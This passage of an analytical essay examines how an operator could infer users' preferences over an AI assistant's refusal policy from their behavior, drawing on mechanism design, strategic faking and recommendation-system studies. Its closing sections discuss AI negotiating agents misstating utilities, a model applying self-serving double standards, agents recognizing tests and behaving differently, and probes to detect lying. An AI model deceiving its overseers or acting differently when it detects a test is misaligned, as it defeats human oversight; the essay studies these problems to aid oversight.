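The operator might not be able to work out what x should be even from a perfect account of why people made their past choices, because people can care about outcomes they have never encountered. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) defines a person's values to include how they would judge an outcome if it arose, even if they have never thought about it. A record of past choices covers only the situations a person has been in, and most of those concern their own life.

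Two subscribers might both always keep a strict filter on. One finds violent scenes upsetting but is happy for an assistant to help a novelist write them. The other thinks an assistant should refuse to write them for anyone. Their records are identical, but on the question of a shared refusal policy, the first belongs with group A and the second with group B.

This error could be large. If 70 of 100 subscribers use the filter, an operator might conclude that 70% want a low x. But if 40 of those 70 would leave other people free to choose, as would the 30 who don't use it, only 30% want a low x. Knowing why people turned the filter on would help the operator only if their reasons included a view about other people.

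Some past choices do affect others, as when a parent sets a filter for a child or an administrator sets one for a school. Most people have made few such choices, and when they did, they often had to consider what their role required. A school administrator may choose the strictest filter to avoid complaints from parents, whatever she thinks an assistant should say to adults.

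## What people can gain by changing choices they know are being read

Once groups A and B know that the operator will calculate x from their records, they have a reason to choose differently than they otherwise would, because every choice now also serves as a report to the operator.

Suppose again that A's utility is √x and B's is 1 − x, and that the operator wants to learn the curvature of A's utility without asking. For one month, it lets A choose between an assistant that answers 40% of borderline requests and a coin toss between one that answers all of them and one that answers none. An honest A takes the certain 40%, which gives it a utility of 0.63, compared with an expected utility of 0.50 from the toss. A group whose utility was x would take the toss. If A takes the toss and this convinces the operator that A's utility is x, the Nash solution moves from x = 1/3 to x = 1/2, as it did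 when A lied in words.

### The revelation principle

The same problem affects any rule that turns choices into a value of x. Suppose A and B know the rule, and each makes the choices that serve it best. The operator could get the same x with a questionnaire:

1. Each group states its utility.
2. A computer works out which choices a group with that utility would have made under the original rule.
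3. The operator applies the original rule to those choices.

Neither group can gain by lying on the questionnaire, because a lie would only make the computer pick choices that suit a group with different wishes. This is why a rule that asks for utilities and rewards truthful answers can achieve whatever a rule achieves by reading choices, a result economists call the revelation principle. So if no rule that rewards truthful answers can produce an outcome, reading choices can't produce it either.

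The limits on truthful rules therefore apply to behavior as well. If each group has a set of choices that is best whatever the other group does, the matching questionnaire is strategyproof. Under the conditions of Hylland's theorem, the questionnaire and the rule based on choices must then both be random dictatorships.

### When a false choice costs more than a false statement

The questionnaire argument assumes that choices have no consequences, because the computer only calculates them and nobody carries them out. In reality, A can claim a different curvature without losing anything, but if it takes the coin toss, it loses 0.13 on average in the month of the test.

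Because people lose something by changing their choices, an operator can sometimes learn from those choices what no questionnaire could reveal. Suppose the operator wants to raise x only if A's members feel strongly about refusals. A member who feels strongly naturally rephrases 10 refused requests a month, and one who doesn't rephrases 8. Rephrasing d more requests than comes naturally lowers a member's utility by 0.05 × d², and the higher x raises it by 6 whether or not the member feels strongly.

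| Rephrased requests needed for a higher x | Cost if members feel strongly | Cost if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 5 | 7.2 |

If the operator requires 10, members who don't feel strongly will fake the other two. If it requires 20, only members who feel strongly will find it worthwhile. The operator then learns who feels strongly, even though every record is either exaggerated or irrelevant to the decision. The questionnaire can't reproduce this result. If a computer did the rephrasing, members who don't feel strongly would claim that they do, because they would no longer lose 7.2 by claiming it.

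According to *Score-based mechanisms* (2024), Kephart and Conitzer (2016) identified conditions on the cost of false reports under which an operator loses nothing by considering only truthful rules. When those conditions fail, as in the example, rules that lead people to exaggerate can do better. *Score-based mechanisms* also shows that Roger Myerson's broader 1982 version of the revelation principle still holds when misreporting is costly. In that version, the operator asks people what they want, recommends an action that they must actually carry out, and bases its decision on the result.

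Getting information this way can take a lot of effort. Members who feel strongly gain 6 from the higher x but lose 5 to the effort of rephrasing requests they would otherwise have dropped. The method also works only if changing their choices is harder for people who lack the preference than for people who have it. If members who don't feel strongly had more free time, so that rephrasing was less of a burden, they could reach 20 as well.

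### Patience

A group usually loses from a false choice immediately and benefits from it later. Suppose such a choice lowers A's payoff by 2 now and raises it by 0.5 in every later period. The later gains are worth 0.5 × δ/(1 − δ) today, where δ is A's discount factor, the weight A puts on the next period relative to the current one.

| Discount factor | Value of later gains | Cost now | Does faking pay? |
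|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 2 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 | A breaks even |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | No |

The operator can change this calculation by limiting how long a choice counts. If it discards old records and recalculates x after five periods, the gains are worth only 1.84 to A even at a discount factor of 0.9, so faking no longer leaves A better off. If the operator waited six periods, faking would still benefit A.

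*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies how patience affects a seller who learns from a buyer's behavior. The model comes from online advertising, where a company may buy thousands of slots a day from the same seller. In each round, the seller offers a price between $0 and $1, and the buyer accepts or refuses. The seller announces in advance how it will adjust its prices, and the buyer then chooses the strategy that serves her best.

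Suppose each slot is worth 80 cents to the buyer, but she refuses every price above 5 cents. A standard learning algorithm will earn nothing at higher prices and settle near 5 cents. By the usual measure, it has done well, because no other fixed price would have earned more from a buyer who behaved like that. Amin and colleagues therefore measure the seller's loss against what a truthful buyer would have paid at the best fixed price.

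For every pricing algorithm, there is provably some buyer who causes the seller a loss of at least one-twelfth of her "horizon", the sum of the weights she puts on all the rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, a buyer with a discount factor of 0.9 has a horizon of about 10, so the minimum loss is about 83 cents. If she doesn't discount the future, her horizon is 10,000 and the minimum loss is about $833. The average loss per round then never shrinks toward zero, however long the seller spends learning.

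The proof uses the same idea as the questionnaire. Suppose the seller replaced the series of offers with a single sale. The buyer states what a slot is worth to her, a computer plays all the rounds for her, and the seller carries out the trade from one round, drawn at random with the buyer's own weights as probabilities. The buyer does best to tell the truth, since the computer then plays her best strategy. But no single sale that makes truth-telling best can collect nearly the full value from every possible buyer, so the series of offers can't either. In a single sale at a fixed price of 50 cents, for example, a buyer who values the slot at $1 keeps 50 cents, and one who values it at 49 cents buys nothing.

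A seller can still learn quickly what the slots are worth to a patient buyer if it sets prices at random, regardless of her answers, because she then has no reason to lie. However, she is honest only because the seller won't use the information.

### Learning from impatient buyers

Impatient buyers are easier to learn from. In one of Amin and colleagues' algorithms, for a buyer whose value never changes, the price starts at $1 and falls by a fixed percentage each time she refuses. Once she accepts a price, it stays the same for as long as she keeps accepting. For a series of 10,000 rounds, they recommend cuts of about 1%. A refusal therefore costs the buyer a whole round's purchase and lowers later prices only slightly. From their model, one can calculate when she will stop holding out:

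| Buyer's discount factor | Highest price she accepts, as a share of her value |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 92% |
| 0.99 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 9% |

Their guarantee has the same pattern. The average loss per round shrinks toward zero only if the buyer's horizon is much shorter than the square root of the number of rounds. The buyer in the middle row doesn't meet this condition, because that square root is 100 here and the buyer's horizon is also 100.

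Another algorithm handles buyers whose values vary from round to round. It works in phases, each twice as long as the one before. The seller first tests every price on a list by offering it a set number of times, whatever the buyer answers. For the rest of the phase, it charges the price that earned the most. The buyer's answers after the test don't affect any future price, so she has a reason to lie only during the test. But she would have to keep lying through all the test offers, giving up good purchases along the way. A longer test makes the seller's estimates more accurate and increases what the buyer loses by lying.

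An operator could copy this design by announcing a test period, offering subscribers various settings of x on a fixed schedule, and then fixing x for a long time. But the seller's guarantee depends on the buyer being impatient. Amin and colleagues consider this realistic for advertisers, since an ad for a film is almost worthless long after the film's release. Groups who expect to live with x for years have more reason to be patient. An operator that needs to launch a product soon may even be less patient than these groups.

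The analogy is also loose because a revenue-maximizing seller will use whatever it learns against the buyer. An operator looking for a fair x has no such aim, so it doesn't need to match the earnings of a fully informed seller and could reach a reasonable agreement with much less information. But the interests of A and B are still opposed, and either group can gain at the other's expense by misleading the operator.

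### Faking that has to continue

So far, a single untypical choice has been enough to convince the operator. Suppose A must make several in a row, losing 2 each time, before it gains 0.5 a period. At a discount factor of 0.9, A loses 3.80 by making two such choices and gains 4.05, so faking is barely worthwhile. If it must make three, it loses 5.42 and gains only 3.65.

*The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect in subsidies for less polluting travel. An authority pays more to people who need more persuasion, so someone who likes cycling can gain by pretending to prefer driving. In earlier models, people could declare a false profile and the authority would believe them. In this model, the authority infers each person's profile from their trips, so a cyclist who wants the higher subsidy has to travel as a driver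 would.

Araldo and colleagues separate the result of faking into a gain from higher subsidies and a cost from less suitable trips. They prove that the expected gain in period t is at most

R × √((t − 1) × D/2)

R is the difference in expected utility between the highest and lowest subsidies. D measures how much each trip helps the authority tell a faker from an honest person. The limit is zero in the first period, when the authority has seen no trips, and rises as the authority sees more of them.

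If an honest person cycles 60% of the time and a faker 40%, D is about 0.08. A faker who loses at least half of R in each period then can't make a net gain in any of the first seven periods. If the faker cycled 50% of the time instead, D would be about 0.02, and the same loss would rule out a net gain for 25 periods. Araldo and colleagues conclude from this that an authority may benefit from finding people hard to tell apart. But a faker who stays closer to her normal behavior also loses less. In this example the loss would fall by half, and faking would again be ruled out for only seven periods.

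In simulations based on travel choices in London, honest behavior was more profitable than faking, but faking was more profitable when the authority believed whatever people declared. The highest subsidy was only £0.90, so there was little to gain. The simulated fakers also imitated one profile consistently and didn't plan ahead. A more calculating person might fake only on days when the weather made cycling unpleasant anyway. Similarly, a member of A could rephrase refused requests only when she had time to spare.

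### People who care what their choices reveal

People may also change their choices to protect their privacy. Cummings, Echenique and Wierman (2014), in *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice*, describe a woman who likes political blog a best but reads blog b because someone is monitoring her and she does not want to reveal her views. In their model, she cares about both the blog she reads and what an observer will conclude from her choice.

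The paper assumes that the person choosing always prefers to reveal less, and that her underlying ranking of the blogs doesn't depend on what she reveals. These assumptions would normally put strong limits on behavior, but the paper proves that any set of choices is still compatible with any underlying ranking. The observer therefore can't narrow down her preferences, even by designing the menus himself. With ordinary purchases, by contrast, Afriat's theorem identifies records of choices that no sensible preferences could explain.

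This is because her preference for revealing less never determines her choice. If she picks *a* from a menu of *a*, *b* and *c*, she reveals that she prefers *a* to *b* and to *c*, while picking *b* reveals that she prefers *b* to *a* and to *c*. Neither choice reveals everything the other does, so she may find either one more embarrassing, and an observer can explain whatever she picks by supposing that she was avoiding the greater embarrassment. The result also holds if she expects the observer to allow for her concern about privacy.

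Choices become more informative if the embarrassment follows a simple formula. In Cummings and colleagues' additive model, choosing a from a, b and c is worth

u(a) − v(a, b) − v(a, c)

where u(a) is the value of the blog to her, and v(a, b) is the penalty for revealing that she prefers a to b. Some sets of choices contradict this formula. Suppose she picks c when the menu is a and c, but a when b is also available. Adding b made c less attractive relative to a, so revealing that she prefers c to b must carry a larger penalty than revealing that she prefers a to b. If similar switches imply that the penalty is larger for a fourth blog, d, than for c, and larger for a than for d, no set of penalties fits.

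That test needs menus of three or more options. If the observer sees only choices between pairs, each penalty affects a single comparison, and the additive model can again fit any choices with any ranking. Labelers in RLHF usually compare pairs, so their answers alone couldn't show whether they were hiding their true preferences.

An operator who can limit the penalties learns more from people's choices. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month extra for an assistant that rarely refuses, and the operator is confident that she would pay at most $5 to change what her choice reveals. The assistant must then be worth at least $15 a month to her, apart from any effect on her reputation. Choices with stakes well above that $5 therefore stay informative, even if smaller ones don't.

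A and B care about what their choices reveal only because the operator's conclusions affect x. This makes their behavior easier to interpret, because the operator knows which conclusions each group wants it to reach. If a member of B turns off her strict filter knowing that this will count in favor of a higher x, she is unlikely to be doing it to help B. Choices that harm a group's bargaining position are therefore better evidence than choices that improve it, if the people making them understand the rule.

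### Using records from before the rule

The simplest way to avoid strategic choices is to use records from before anyone knew they would count. Cummings and colleagues suggest that companies and intelligence agencies may dislike discussing their monitoring partly because observations lose their value once people know about them.

Using old records works only if people didn't expect the operator to use them. It probably works only once, because subscribers who have seen an operator calculate x from old records will expect it to do so again. The records also become outdated because they describe what people wanted from earlier assistants, and the operator can't replace them without collecting choices that people may make strategically. If the operator keeps its monitoring secret to avoid this, it would be using people's behavior to set terms for them without their knowledge, and it would lose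 the advantage as soon as they found out.

### Giving the record less weight

An operator can also reduce faking by promising that records will count for less. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show why it may want to give them less weight than would be best for prediction. In their model, each person has a natural level of some behavior, such as how often she would use a strict filter if nobody were counting. Her record is

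natural level + weight × gaming ability

The weight is how strongly the operator's decision depends on the record. Gaming ability is how much a person changes her behavior in response, either because faking is easy for her or because she has a lot to gain. The operator wants its decision to match her natural level.

People differ in how well they can game a record, so a high record may belong to someone with a high natural level or to someone who is good at faking. The more weight the operator gives the record, the harder it is to tell these two kinds of people apart. If everyone had the same gaming ability, the operator could subtract the same amount from every record and lose no information.

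In the paper's numerical example, natural levels and gaming ability vary by the same amount and are unrelated. An operator who ignores faking starts with a weight of 1. After people react, the best weight for the new data is 0.5. People then fake less, so the best weight rises to 0.8, and after further adjustments it settles at about 0.68. The table compares the average squared error of the operator's decisions at this and other weights, scaled so that ignoring the records gives an error of 1.

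| Weight | How the operator chooses it | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It ignores the records | 1.00 |
| 1 | It assumes that nobody will fake | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | It adjusts the weight until the data no longer suggest a change | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | It commits in advance to the weight with the smallest error | 0.29 |

At a weight of 0.68, the operator is already making the best use of the data it has, so reducing the weight slightly does almost no harm, and it improves the data by reducing faking. The best weight falls further when faking is easier. If everyone changed their behavior twice as much in response to the same weight, the best weight would be about 0.42.

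The operator has to keep its promise to use a weight of 0.59. Once people have responded to that weight, their records are accurate enough that a weight of 0.74 would give better predictions. If they expect the operator to switch, they will fake more from the start. Competition makes the promise harder to keep. Frankel and Kartik note that a bank that underuses credit data puts itself at a disadvantage to its rivals, and they suggest that government intervention could improve the outcome in such markets. An AI company that ignored some of what it knew about its users might have the same problem.

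Ball (2020), whose work they summarize, extends the model to several kinds of data at once and finds that, under certain conditions, the operator should put less weight on all of them. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) developed a way to estimate such rules from real data and tested it in a field experiment.

Frankel and Kartik's result can reverse if the operator also cares enough about gaming ability. This could plausibly happen with A and B. People who feel strongly about refusals have more to gain from faking, so the amount they fake may show how strongly they feel. But it may also show that they have more time or better organization, and the operator can't tell which from the record. A low weight also moves every decision toward the average, so a group with unusual preferences gets less of what it wants, even if it never faked anything.

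### Estimating the cost of faking

If the operator knew how difficult faking was for each person, it could work out how much each had changed her behavior and correct for it. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) studies the harder case where this difficulty is unknown and varies between people. In its main example, spammers change their emails to get past a filter, which sees only the altered versions. Over time, the filter's average loss comes close to that of the best fixed filter, judged on the emails spammers would have sent in response to that fixed filter.

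Dong and colleagues require, among other conditions, that the burden of faking grow more than in proportion to the amount of faking. If it grew only in proportion, anyone who gained from a small change would gain more from a larger one, without limit. This seems reasonable for A and B, since rephrasing one extra request is easy but rephrasing a hundred is not.

The other condition is harder to meet. The spam filter gets feedback after each decision on whether the email really was spam, and uses it to improve, but the operator of a shared assistant never finds out what x a group truly wanted. The operator could compare records from before and after announcing the rule and subtract the average change. This would remove only the faking that everyone has in common, and in Frankel and Kartik's model the damage comes from differences in how much people fake.

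### Pooling many people

The operator can also combine the records of so many people that no single person has much influence. In the discounting example, an untypical choice lost the person 2 and gained her 0.5 a period. If x depends equally on 100 people, one person's choice might gain her only 0.005 a period, a total of 0.045 at a discount factor of 0.9. She would have no reason to fake her choice even if she were very patient.

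But if all 100 faked together, each would give up 2 and gain 4.5. All would benefit, but each would do even better by behaving naturally while the others faked. Pooling therefore protects the operator as long as group members can't make one another take part.

*Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2021) contrasts individual buyers on eBay with the companies that bid for online advertising on behalf of many advertisers. A person who buys one item on eBay has no reason to worry about how the bid will affect later auctions. The advertising companies meet the same sellers billions of times a day, so they can gain by distorting the data that sellers use to set prices. A group whose members let one organization or piece of software make their choices would be in a similar position.

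Amin and colleagues mention an arrangement that removes the incentive completely. If a seller meets a new buyer in every round and sets each price only from the behavior of earlier buyers, no buyer can affect her own price. An operator could do the same by setting x for new subscribers from the records of previous ones. This would work only if new subscribers wanted roughly what the previous ones wanted, and the previous ones didn't care what happened after they left. Members of A and B who want a particular refusal policy for everyone, not just themselves, would still have a reason to fake their choices.

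## Evidence of changed behavior under observation, in people and in AI systems

In theory, people choose differently once they know someone is learning from their choices. Music and video platforms are a good place to check this, because they select content based on users' past behavior and many users know it.

### Listeners who train their algorithm

For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people to use it. They analyzed data from 657, after removing those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways. They told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what music the general population likes.

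Everyone then listened for two five-minute sessions. The first was a warm-up, and participants were asked to behave as they would on a service like Spotify. Before the second, some participants read that the algorithm would now give more weight to their likes and dislikes, and others read that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. The rest received no new information.

The player picked songs at random regardless of what people did, so any differences between the groups came from their beliefs about the algorithm, not from the music.

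Participants who thought likes and dislikes counted most liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, while those who thought listening time counted most did so for 6.4. The paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9, although these averages produce 1.8. People who received no new information were in between, about three songs from each group.

The descriptions had less effect on listening time, which barely changed on average. People who thought time counted varied it more from song to song, and people who thought likes counted varied it less. Both differences would be expected if people were using time as a signal, but neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

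The promise of recommendations also led participants to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes, make 3.0 more skips within the first five seconds of a song, and click the player's other controls 6.9 more times. They spent roughly a fifth less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to provide more feedback.

Participants may simply have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this:

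- Each participant saw only one account of the study's purpose, so it was hard to guess what the researchers were comparing. The promise of recommendations also gave no hint about which behavior counted.
- People who read about listening time used likes and dislikes less, though their instructions mentioned neither.
- The promise led people under 35 to make 5.6 more fast skips, and older people only 1.3 more. A wish to please shouldn't depend on age.

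The drop in likes and dislikes is the most persuasive of these results, since young and old people might also differ in how they try to please. But another result counts against the strategic explanation. If people followed the descriptions to get better recommendations, the descriptions should have mattered more to those who expected recommendations, and the experiment found no significant sign of this. Cen and colleagues suggest that participants already believed, from using real platforms, that likes count most. Even so, some participants may have treated the descriptions as instructions. The effect of promising recommendations is therefore better evidence of strategy than the more striking difference in likes. That effect was also larger among frequent users of music services, who gave 4.7 more likes and dislikes when promised recommendations, compared with 1.5 more among the others.

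In a survey afterward, about 47% of participants described adapting their behavior on real platforms to influence what they would see later. Another 28% did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. The 47% figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The survey question also gave examples of such behavior, which may have prompted people to report it.

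### Acting more like one's group

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) surveyed 100 TikTok users in the United States. Around 60% said they did something to shape their feed, most often by watching what they wanted more of (21%) or by giving explicit feedback such as likes and follows (17%). About 30% said they would watch a wider range of videos if TikTok had a private mode that didn't affect recommendations. The sample was small and older than TikTok's usual audience.

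The paper also models how such behavior affects minorities. Suppose a user enjoys 80% of popular videos and 80% of niche videos that the majority dislikes. During a short trial period, the platform shows her both kinds, along with videos that only the majority likes. If she watches something popular and nothing niche, the platform classifies her as a majority user and stops showing her niche videos. On the paper's assumptions, this happens 18% of the time if she watches whatever she likes, and never if she avoids popular videos. Avoiding them is barely worthwhile, since it reduces her enjoyment by 0.27 during the trial and raises it by an expected 0.29 afterward. Majority users don't need to change their behavior.

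In the equilibrium that Haupt and colleagues describe, minority users also watch every niche video, including those they dislike. The platform's rule in their example doesn't require this, because someone who skips everything popular already counts as a minority user. But some survey respondents reported doing it, including one who watched videos from the "correct" category to the end even when they were uninteresting.

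The platform then infers that the minority has narrower tastes than it does. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two types of user, each member of a group that distorts its behavior would do at least as well if the other members behaved naturally. This waste occurs even though the platform and its users have the same goals in the model. One remedy is to promise that watching popular videos won't affect recommendations, so that everyone can watch them freely. In the example, however, the platform may then recommend niche videos to fewer of the people who want them.

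Honest behavior doesn't necessarily protect users with minority tastes. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) studies a recommendation system that keeps only the strongest patterns in users' ratings. If majority and minority tastes don't overlap and the system ignores the weaker pattern, honest ratings lead it to recommend majority users their favorite items and minority users popular items they don't like. Majority users can sometimes correct this by rating the minority's preferred items highly.

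Both problems could affect the operator of a shared assistant. If members of group B worry that the operator will mistake them for group A, they may set stricter filters than they want. Their records would then make the two groups look more different than they are.

### When a party wants to be misread

Two participants in Cen and colleagues' study gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they didn't care for, because they wanted to hear more rock or punk. This misled the algorithm about their opinion of the song but gave it accurate information about their broader taste. Most strategic users of such platforms want the system to learn what suits them, but some don't. One participant liked and disliked videos almost at random so that YouTube wouldn't know exactly what he wanted. In bargaining, by contrast, A gains if the operator believes something false about A's utility.

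Workers paid by the item may hold back if they expect that high output will lead their employer to raise targets or pay less per item. Economists call this the ratchet effect. To test for it, Cardella and Depew (2016, *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*) paid people to stuff envelopes for a university's alumni association in two ten-minute periods.

Everyone earned 20 cents per envelope in the first period. In one condition, the rate stayed the same in the second period, so participants had no reason to hold back. In another, a worker who completed more than 29 envelopes in the first period would earn only 10 cents per envelope in the second. Other participants worked in groups of seven, where the rate fell for everyone if at least four members completed more than 29. Some of these groups could talk for three minutes beforehand.

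| What determined the second-period rate | Workers | Average first-period output | Completed 29 or fewer | Completed exactly 28 or 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the rate was fixed | 42 | 34.6 | 24% | 2% |
| The worker's own output | 45 | 29.4 | 71% | 36% |
| The output of a group of seven | 42 | 33.5 | 29% | 10% |
| The output of a group of seven, after a talk | 49 | 31.7 | 53% | 37% |

When pay depended on individual output, an employer who judged workers' ability by their output would have underestimated it by 15%. Workers who held back lost 20 cents for each envelope they left undone. But someone who could complete 35 envelopes in the first period and 45 in the second would earn $14.80 in total by stopping at 29 in the first period, compared with $11.50 by working at full speed throughout.

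The group results are relevant to pooling many people's records so that no one person has much influence. When workers in a group couldn't talk, their output did not differ significantly from that of workers with a fixed rate. Cardella and Depew attribute this to free riding, since each worker could hope that others would hold back. After three minutes of conversation, many workers held back again, although nobody could enforce an agreement because they worked behind partitions and the experimenter counted their envelopes in private. Pooling may therefore give an operator little protection against groups like A and B, whose members can talk whenever they like. The evidence that workers held back is weaker here than under individual pay, because the difference in average output was only marginally significant, but the cluster at 28 and 29 is hard to explain otherwise.

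Holding back also had a lasting effect. In the second period, workers whose pay depended on their own output completed 39.8 envelopes on average, compared with 44.6 for those with a fixed rate. Lower pay doesn't seem to be the main reason. Some of these workers were now earning only 10 cents, but an additional group of 51 people, whose rate fell to 10 cents regardless of output, still averaged 43.6. Cardella and Depew conclude that the workers who held back had become somewhat slower because they missed out on practice. Similarly, members of B who use strict filters for months to influence x could get used to them.

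The experiment made strategy unusually easy, because workers knew exactly where the limit was and what would happen if they crossed it. Earlier experiments, which Cardella and Depew review, had mixed results:

- In a 1998 study by Chaudhuri, most participants revealed their ability, but the people playing employers seldom punished them for it.
- Cooper and colleagues found in 1999 that students and Chinese managers held back to avoid higher production targets.
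- Charness and colleagues found the effect in 2011, but it almost disappeared when workers and firms had to compete.
- Bellemare and Shearer found in 2015 that workers at a tree-planting firm produced less during a trial period when low output could earn them a higher rate later.

People therefore seem to mislead an observer mainly when they can see how doing so would benefit them. With a published formula for calculating x from records, they could easily see how to benefit.

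### When the party is an AI system

A and B could each send an AI agent to negotiate for them. The operator might then ask each agent what principles it follows, watch its choices, and compare them with its answer.

*Alignment Revisited* made this comparison for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It used 23 general questions, such as whether employees should be paid according to their contribution, each in ten wordings. It then used specific scenarios in which only one of two options fit the principle, changing one detail at a time.

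The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between how often a model endorsed a principle in general and how often its choices in the scenarios fit that principle.

| Type of question | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 24 | 42 |
| Risk | 47 | 26 |
| Fairness | 20 | 25 |
| Reciprocity | 62 | 29 |
| Other | 32 | 63 |
| **All questions** | **37** | **36** |

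Claude isn't in the table because it gave neutral answers to an average of 84% of the general questions. It did make choices in the scenarios, and these were sometimes the only evidence of its preferences.

GPT-4.1 agreed that pay should depend on contribution. When a scenario described a colleague who contributed 5% less than others but demanded equal bonuses, the model attributed the demand to self-interest. When the model itself was the employee who contributed less, it explained the same demand by saying that performance is hard to measure. In a negotiation, an agent that speaks for group A might similarly judge a refusal policy by different standards than it would as a neutral adviser.

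These gaps are probably a poor measure of how far models depart from their stated values. Some apparent contradictions may be more detailed preferences. GPT-4.1 accepted sacrificing one person to save five, but not two to save five, and many people would see no conflict there. Some of the general questions were about what people usually do, such as how they choose partners, rather than what the model favors. The choices were also hypothetical, so they are closer to statements than to the choices with real consequences that economists usually study. All three models are now old, and current ones may behave differently.

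The gaps also don't show that the models were being strategic, since both people and models can make inconsistent choices without intending to mislead. But the experiment does show that the models were sensitive to what came earlier in a conversation. A model that had already stated a principle tended to make later choices that matched it, so the researchers had to begin a new session for each question. An operator who asked an agent about its principles and then tested it in the same conversation would see more consistency than the agent would otherwise show.

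### Recognizing a test

Behavioral tests of an AI agent are useful only if the agent would act the same way in a real negotiation. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. Many test questions are easy to recognize as tests. For example, few real users would ask an assistant to choose between two invented dating partners, described only by looks and income, and answer with a single letter.

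Suppose the operator thinks there is a 50% chance that A's agent would misstate A's utility whenever it took a negotiation to be real. The operator runs 20 practice negotiations in which the correct answer is known, and the agent is truthful in all of them. How reassuring this is depends on how often a dishonest agent would recognize a practice negotiation:

| Chance of recognizing each test | Chance that a dishonest agent passes all 20 | Chance that the agent is dishonest, given that it passed |
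|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in a million | Almost zero |
| 90% | 12% | 11% |
| 99% | 82% | 45% |

If the agent recognizes nearly every test, the operator learns almost nothing from 20 perfect results. The calculation also assumes that the agent recognizes each test independently. If all 20 share a feature that identifies them as tests, an agent that recognizes one will probably recognize the rest, and more tests of the same kind add little information.

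An agent may behave differently in tests without trying to deceive anyone. It may treat an obvious exercise as fiction, or answer as it would in an exam. Bad behavior in an unrealistic test is therefore also weak evidence of what an agent would do when the result matters.

Making the tests more realistic helps, but the operator would need to know how realistic they seem to the agent, and the agent's own answer may not be reliable. In one scenario in *Alignment Revisited*, GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner when it played a man called Peter, and the richer one when it played a woman called Kate. Gender was the only relevant change, but GPT-4.1 explained Kate's choice in terms of compatibility and didn't mention gender.

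### Looking inside the model

That example also shows an advantage of studying AI systems. Researchers can put the same model in the same situation again, with no memory of the first time, and change a single detail to see whether it affects the choice, which they can't do with a human negotiator.

Operators can also examine a model's internal activity, for example by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect patterns in it. An operator could give copies of an agent known utilities, instruct some copies to report them truthfully and others to lie, and train a probe to tell the two apart. The probe could then be used during a real negotiation. A similar probe might detect whether the agent is treating a situation as a test, which would help the operator decide how much to trust its behavior there.

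A probe of an agent's internal activity could supply evidence that behavior can't. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, a player's call didn't show whether she hoped to win or lose. But a probe has to be trained on examples, and if lying on instruction produces different internal activity from lying for some other reason, a probe trained on instructed lies may miss the lies the operator wants to detect. The operator can't easily check this, because that requires real cases in which the operator already knows that the agent was lying.

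Even a perfect probe of an agent that negotiates for people would miss lies that those people tell the agent. Suppose A tells its agent the same lie about curvature that it could have told the operator. The agent believes the lie and reports it faithfully, so the probe finds no deception, and A gains as much as it would have by lying to the operator directly. Inspection can show what the agent is trying to achieve, but the operator would still have to find out whether that is what A wants.
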